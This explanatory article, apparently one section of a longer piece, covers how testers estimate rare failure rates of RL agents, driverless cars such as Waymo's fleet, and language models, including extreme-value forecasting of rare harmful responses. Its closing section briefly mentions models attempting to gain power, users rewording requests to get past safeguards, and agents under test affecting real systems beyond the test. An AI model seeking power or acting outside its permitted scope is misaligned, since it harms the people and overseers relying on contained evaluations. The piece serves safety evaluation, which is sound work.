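| Simulated racing car | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Simulated humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Simulated racing car | Rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 | 15 |
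| Simulated humanoid | Rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |
| Simulated car, two-lane highway | Rate within 30% | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated car, roundabout | Rate within 30% | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | Rate within 30% | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |

The last row compares a real test with a calculation, because driving a car round a track 25 million times is not feasible. The figures for the automated cars also leave out the simulated driving used to train the traffic.

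To check the highway estimate, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million drives in normal simulated traffic. The crash rates, mix of crash types and speeds at impact all agreed. At the normal rate, those drives would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to check the total rate fairly well but gives only a weak check on any one type of crash. In one version of the method, the network learned from the same altered traffic it was producing. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. They corrected this by collecting all the training data with a fixed traffic policy.

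### Starting from hazards or difficult states

All these methods need a definition of failure and a probability for each disturbance, but a hazard analysis can begin without either. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts safety engineer Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to reinforcement learning policies.

The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as injury or a destroyed drone, and the states that could lead to them, such as flying too close to an obstacle. The analyst then divides the mission into phases and considers how the policy's actions could be unsafe in each. The policy might fail to act when it should, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or act too weakly or for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst varies conditions such as wind, sensor noise and the layout of obstacles to see when these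 errors occur, and changes the training to address them.

Senczyszyn and colleagues applied this to a simulated delivery drone that has to fly around a tree. They ran 20 episodes at each wind speed.

| Wind speed | Episodes in which the drone got past the tree |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to its training, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s. Twenty episodes are too few to support that conclusion, because with one failure in 20, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 22%. The test does clearly show that strong wind is a problem, and showing this didn't require knowing how often strong wind occurs.

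The analysis also found that, even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 25 centimetres in episodes that counted as successes, so the success rate does not reflect this danger. In response, Senczyszyn and colleagues changed the reward to penalise flying too close and gave the drone extra training in wind, but they do not report how the retrained drone performed.

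Another approach is to find states that the current policy handles badly and start new training episodes there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called RARE. During training, the algorithm saves states that seem informative because they are unfamiliar or because the policy's predictions about them were poor. It periodically pauses training and runs many episodes from each saved state to estimate the chance of reaching the goal, a technique called statistical model checking. It then compares this estimate with the best result so far from similar states, and trains more where the gap is large. Using the gap instead of the failure rate helps avoid extra training on states that are bad for every policy, where it would not help.

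RARE was tested on a task in which a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail. On one map, RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning.

When a policy fails to reach the goal a quarter of the time, its failures aren't rare. The model checking was also too coarse for rare failures. It kept the error within 0.01 with 95% confidence, so it couldn't distinguish a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes from one that never fails. Even this precision can require about 18,400 episodes per state under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. RARE, like the second policy that Yang, Teh and colleagues use to look for violations, collects more useful training data but doesn't certify the result.

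Restarts can also help estimate a failure rate, using a technique called importance splitting. Suppose the robot comes within ten centimetres of a hazard in one episode out of 100, and one in 100 of those close approaches ends in the hazard, so the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester can save the close approaches, restart many episodes from them, and multiply the two measured rates. With 2,500 episodes for each stage, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 28%. Random testing needs about 125,000 episodes to achieve the same error. However, the saved approaches have to be typical of those that occur naturally, and the method doesn't help with failures that happen without warning.

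### How the estimates can go wrong

Training might remove the failures of earlier versions of an agent and leave new ones. Uesato and colleagues concede that their method would not be enough if the final agent's failures looked nothing like those of its predecessors. Their own results show some sign of this. When they restarted each humanoid from every pose that had caused a fall in training, one of the five agents no longer fell from any of them, although it still fell from other poses. The predictor nevertheless found a failure in every agent within 56 episodes on average, so it had learned more than which specific situations had led to failures in training. That is good evidence for these two tasks, but an entirely new behaviour introduced late in training would be a harder case.

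A selected test can be worse than a random one if the predictor gives a very low risk to something that often causes failures. In the example with awkward and ordinary poses, suppose one further pose in 100,000 always causes a fall, which adds about 10% to the failure rate. The predictor rates the risk from that pose at 1 in 10 billion because earlier versions of the robot handled it. A random test of 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including the pose, while the selected test has about a 0.05% chance. If the selected test did include it, that one fall would have a weight of about 200 and make the estimate about 180 times too high.

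The obvious protection is to set a minimum for the predictions. If no prediction can be below one in a million, the selected test has about a 5% chance of including the pose, and the fall has a weight of about 2. Xu and colleagues include a similar minimum so that no single step can have an enormous weight. Uesato and colleagues use a network that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any in its training data, and suggest running a random test alongside the selected one. If the random test finds several failures, the tester uses its result. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but offers little protection when failures are so rare that the random test finds none.

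Each weight also depends on the assumed probability of the event in normal conditions. If 2% of poses are awkward instead of 1%, the true failure rate in the example is twice the estimate, however well the predictor works. These errors can multiply in traffic. If a crash requires three manoeuvres and real drivers make each twice as often as assumed, the crash is eight times as likely as estimated. With importance sampling, the tester can recalculate the weights from the stored results when better data on poses or driving arrive, without running the policy again.

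Reweighting cannot correct for events the simulator never produces. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that describes driving conditions in six layers, and they model two of them, the road's shape and the objects moving on it. The four they leave out include weather, roadworks and faulty traffic lights. Driving a real car on a track can reveal faults in the car, but the surrounding traffic still follows the model. As with the robot tested only on dry floors, more drives of the same kind cannot show how much bad weather or roadworks would add to the crash rate.

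## What road vehicles and language models in use show

Driverless cars and language models now have records of real use far larger than any test in the earlier experiments. Those records provide little evidence of whether CPO or a Lagrangian method works, because neither kind of system is simply a product of the constrained algorithms described above. A language model may go through something like Safe RLHF, but that is only one stage of its training, and a driverless taxi can get help from a remote human. The records are useful for judging evaluation because they show which failures developers missed before release and how those failures were discovered.

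### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive for their safety record to support a comparison with human drivers. For a record with no deaths, the calculation is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of episodes. About 1.1 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. An automated fleet would have to drive $3/(1.1 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 270 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years.

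Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than people. Over 10 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 110 deaths and the cars about 88. Counts of this size vary by about 10 through chance alone, so a difference of 22 is barely distinguishable from chance, and the hundred cars would need more than 450 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the driving required ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release.

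The arithmetic assumes that the death rate stays constant, the cars do not change, and the test roads resemble the roads the cars will use later. It also ignores everything known about a car except its mileage and its accidents. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects to this omission because nobody would build such a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The researcher and colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

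Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes one death per billion miles, and give a 10% chance to one death per 50 million. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the worse rate falls to 1.6%. If they had initially given the two rates equal chances, it would have fallen only to 13%. Miles without a death are stronger evidence of safety than the zero-failure bound suggests, but only if the engineers' initial confidence was justified. The researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

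### What 271 million driverless miles show

Alphabet's taxi company Waymo has now driven about as far as the zero-failure calculation requires. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares the total with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

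The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, with the human rate assumed to be known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
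| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large. Bias in the human figures is a more serious concern, because they come from police reports and many drivers never report a crash. Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be 74%.

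The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

Some of the figures for single cities are also weak evidence because they cover too few miles. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time.

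Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one to be statistically significant. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a federal report of a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car struck the rider. Even one fatal crash in 271 million miles puts the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate at about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human death rate used earlier.

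Waymo relies partly on simulation to learn more about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about the situations in which people get killed now, but crashes by human drivers don't include situations that only an automated car would get wrong.

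### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, published its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and counts 64 Waymo crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, a 68% reduction. The interval around that reduction is about 60% to 76%, accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes.

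That interval doesn't account for the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. Companies must report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers had to decide which ones a person would have reported. Across all the companies, they kept 22% of 736 crashes. If they had kept twice as many of Waymo's, its advantage would have been 37%. The result also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

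IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and the others do not disclose their mileage. Its president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars were safer on this limited scale, but says the data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Infobae (2026), in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, reports other critics' objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's better record may mainly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo has cited a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with recent models driven by people and found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for distracted or drunk drivers, and the study was still under peer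 review when Waymo cited it.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a different complaint in the same article, arguing that aggregate safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. His objection would be fair even if the crash comparison were entirely accurate, because an overall rate mostly measures common situations.

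*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), by Waymo researchers, describes a driving policy trained on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities, first by imitation alone and then by imitation combined with reinforcement learning from simple rewards. The tests grouped scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well in easy scenarios, which the human data covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenarios.

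A single average could easily have hidden this gain. Suppose hard scenarios make up 1% of a test, and a policy fails in 10% of them and in 0.1% of the rest. Cutting failures in the hard scenarios by 38% lowers the overall failure rate from 0.20% to 0.16%. In a test of 10,000 scenarios, failures would fall from about 20 to 16, a difference that could be due to chance. The study is old and does not show how Waymo trains its current cars.

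### The school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software changed.

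The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

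*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars met school buses thousands of times a week. If they met 2,000 a week during the seven weeks of citations, the 12 citations imply a rough failure rate of one in about 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test of 100 ordinary bus encounters would have had a 92% chance of missing the failure. The true rate was probably higher, since not every violation leads to a citation. Waymo's recall report does not describe how the company tested the August release around school buses, so it is unclear whether it ran too few tests or left out the relevant situation.

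The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had documented 19 incidents when Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about them. Blad reports that the count had reached 23 by late January 2026 and that violations had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, and the August release cannot explain any of those that happened before September.

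At least one later incident had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A test of the driving policy alone would not have included the assistant's error.

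On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The rate per school bus encounter may still have fallen a good deal, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the regulator had far longer to collect later cases. Outsiders can't calculate the change because the total number of incidents is undisclosed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the inquiry is not a finding of fault.

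Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. In the January incident, six vehicles including the Waymo car passed the same stopped bus. The claim may well be true, but a fair comparison must account for the number of encounters on both sides, because human drivers meet far more school buses.

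However many miles it covered, the crash comparison could not have revealed this fault until a car hit a child, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count.

### How much a fleet's record can catch

Real driving has two advantages over every test described so far. Situations occur at their true frequencies, so nobody has to guess the probabilities, and some are situations that no designer thought of. Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 illustrate the second advantage. According to NHTSA, one was for software that might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, and the other was for software that might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Feng and colleagues left weather and roadworks, among other conditions, out of their simulated traffic.

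Even this record has gaps. Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it would not have covered the construction zones. The five cities get hardly any snow. The fleet's record also covers many versions of the software, but a passenger today depends on only one.

Waymo pools the versions because each one alone has too few miles. Pooling can hide a dangerous release. The fleet's latest total is 50 million miles higher than in its previous report. If reports come out every three months, a release in use for two months covers about 33 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, it would have about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance. A release five times as dangerous as the average would have about 1.8, with a 16% chance of having none. Serious crashes are therefore an unreliable way to detect a bad release. Minor crashes and traffic violations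 are much more common and can be used to detect one sooner, provided that they come from the same faults.

The other drawback is that the evidence arrives after the event. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, the car did better than an attentive driver would have, but it would have been better to learn this in simulation.

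### Forecasting rare responses from language models

A language model can answer millions of queries after a test of a few thousand, so its developer faces the same problem as the car makers in Kalra and Paddock's study. By the zero-failure bound, a test of 1,000 queries with no harmful responses is still consistent with a rate of up to 3,000 harmful responses per million.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer many times and a harmful one occasionally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Estimating this probability gives a tester more information than recording one answer as good or bad, because it can show that a query that produced a harmless answer had a substantial chance of producing a harmful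 one.

The forecast comes from the riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, suggests that the upper end of many distributions follows a simple curve. For an elicitation probability $p$, the relevant scale is

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

On this scale, the highest value among $n$ queries should rise roughly linearly with $\ln n$. The tester ranks the test queries by $\psi$, fits a line to the highest ones, and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

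Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the tenth riskiest $10^{-9}$. About one query in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, so $10^{-9}$ is roughly the highest probability to expect among 100 queries. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 9 to 6, or by a third. If $\psi$ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by a third of its current value.

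| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

With one answer per query, the original test would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour. If the line holds, the riskiest query in a million produces it about once in 60 attempts. Adding up the whole extrapolated curve gives about one harmful response in 7.5 million queries, or more than 100 in a billion. Most of these responses come from queries so unusual that a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly include none of them.

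Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict when unwanted behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power, would emerge for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This is a considerable achievement for so small a sample, but the forecasts can be imprecise even when they are useful. In the example, changing the tenth-riskiest probability from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ lowers the forecast for a million queries from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 340, and changing it to $10^{-10}$ raises the forecast to 1 in 20. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet added estimates of uncertainty, and they suggest testing in each case whether the assumed curve fits.

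The method also needs test queries that resemble the ones people will send. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses an odd phrasing that gets past the model's training. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of these, and a curve fitted to ordinary queries does not reflect them. People who set out to misuse a model make this problem worse because they keep rewording a request until something works, so their queries are not random draws.

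A developer can make a test more like real use by drawing its queries from past use or from a small trial release. Jones and colleagues also propose tracking the highest elicitation probability while the model is in use, so that developers could see how close it was getting to an unwanted behaviour and how much longer it could run at low risk. Developers can instead search for harmful queries directly, as the adversarial methods do for robots and cars, but a search alone does not show how often users would send them.

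These forecasts treat each query and its answer as a self-contained event, which works less well for a model that can act on other computers. In 2026, AI agents being tested affected real systems outside the test, so testers can be wrong even about which systems an evaluation can affect.
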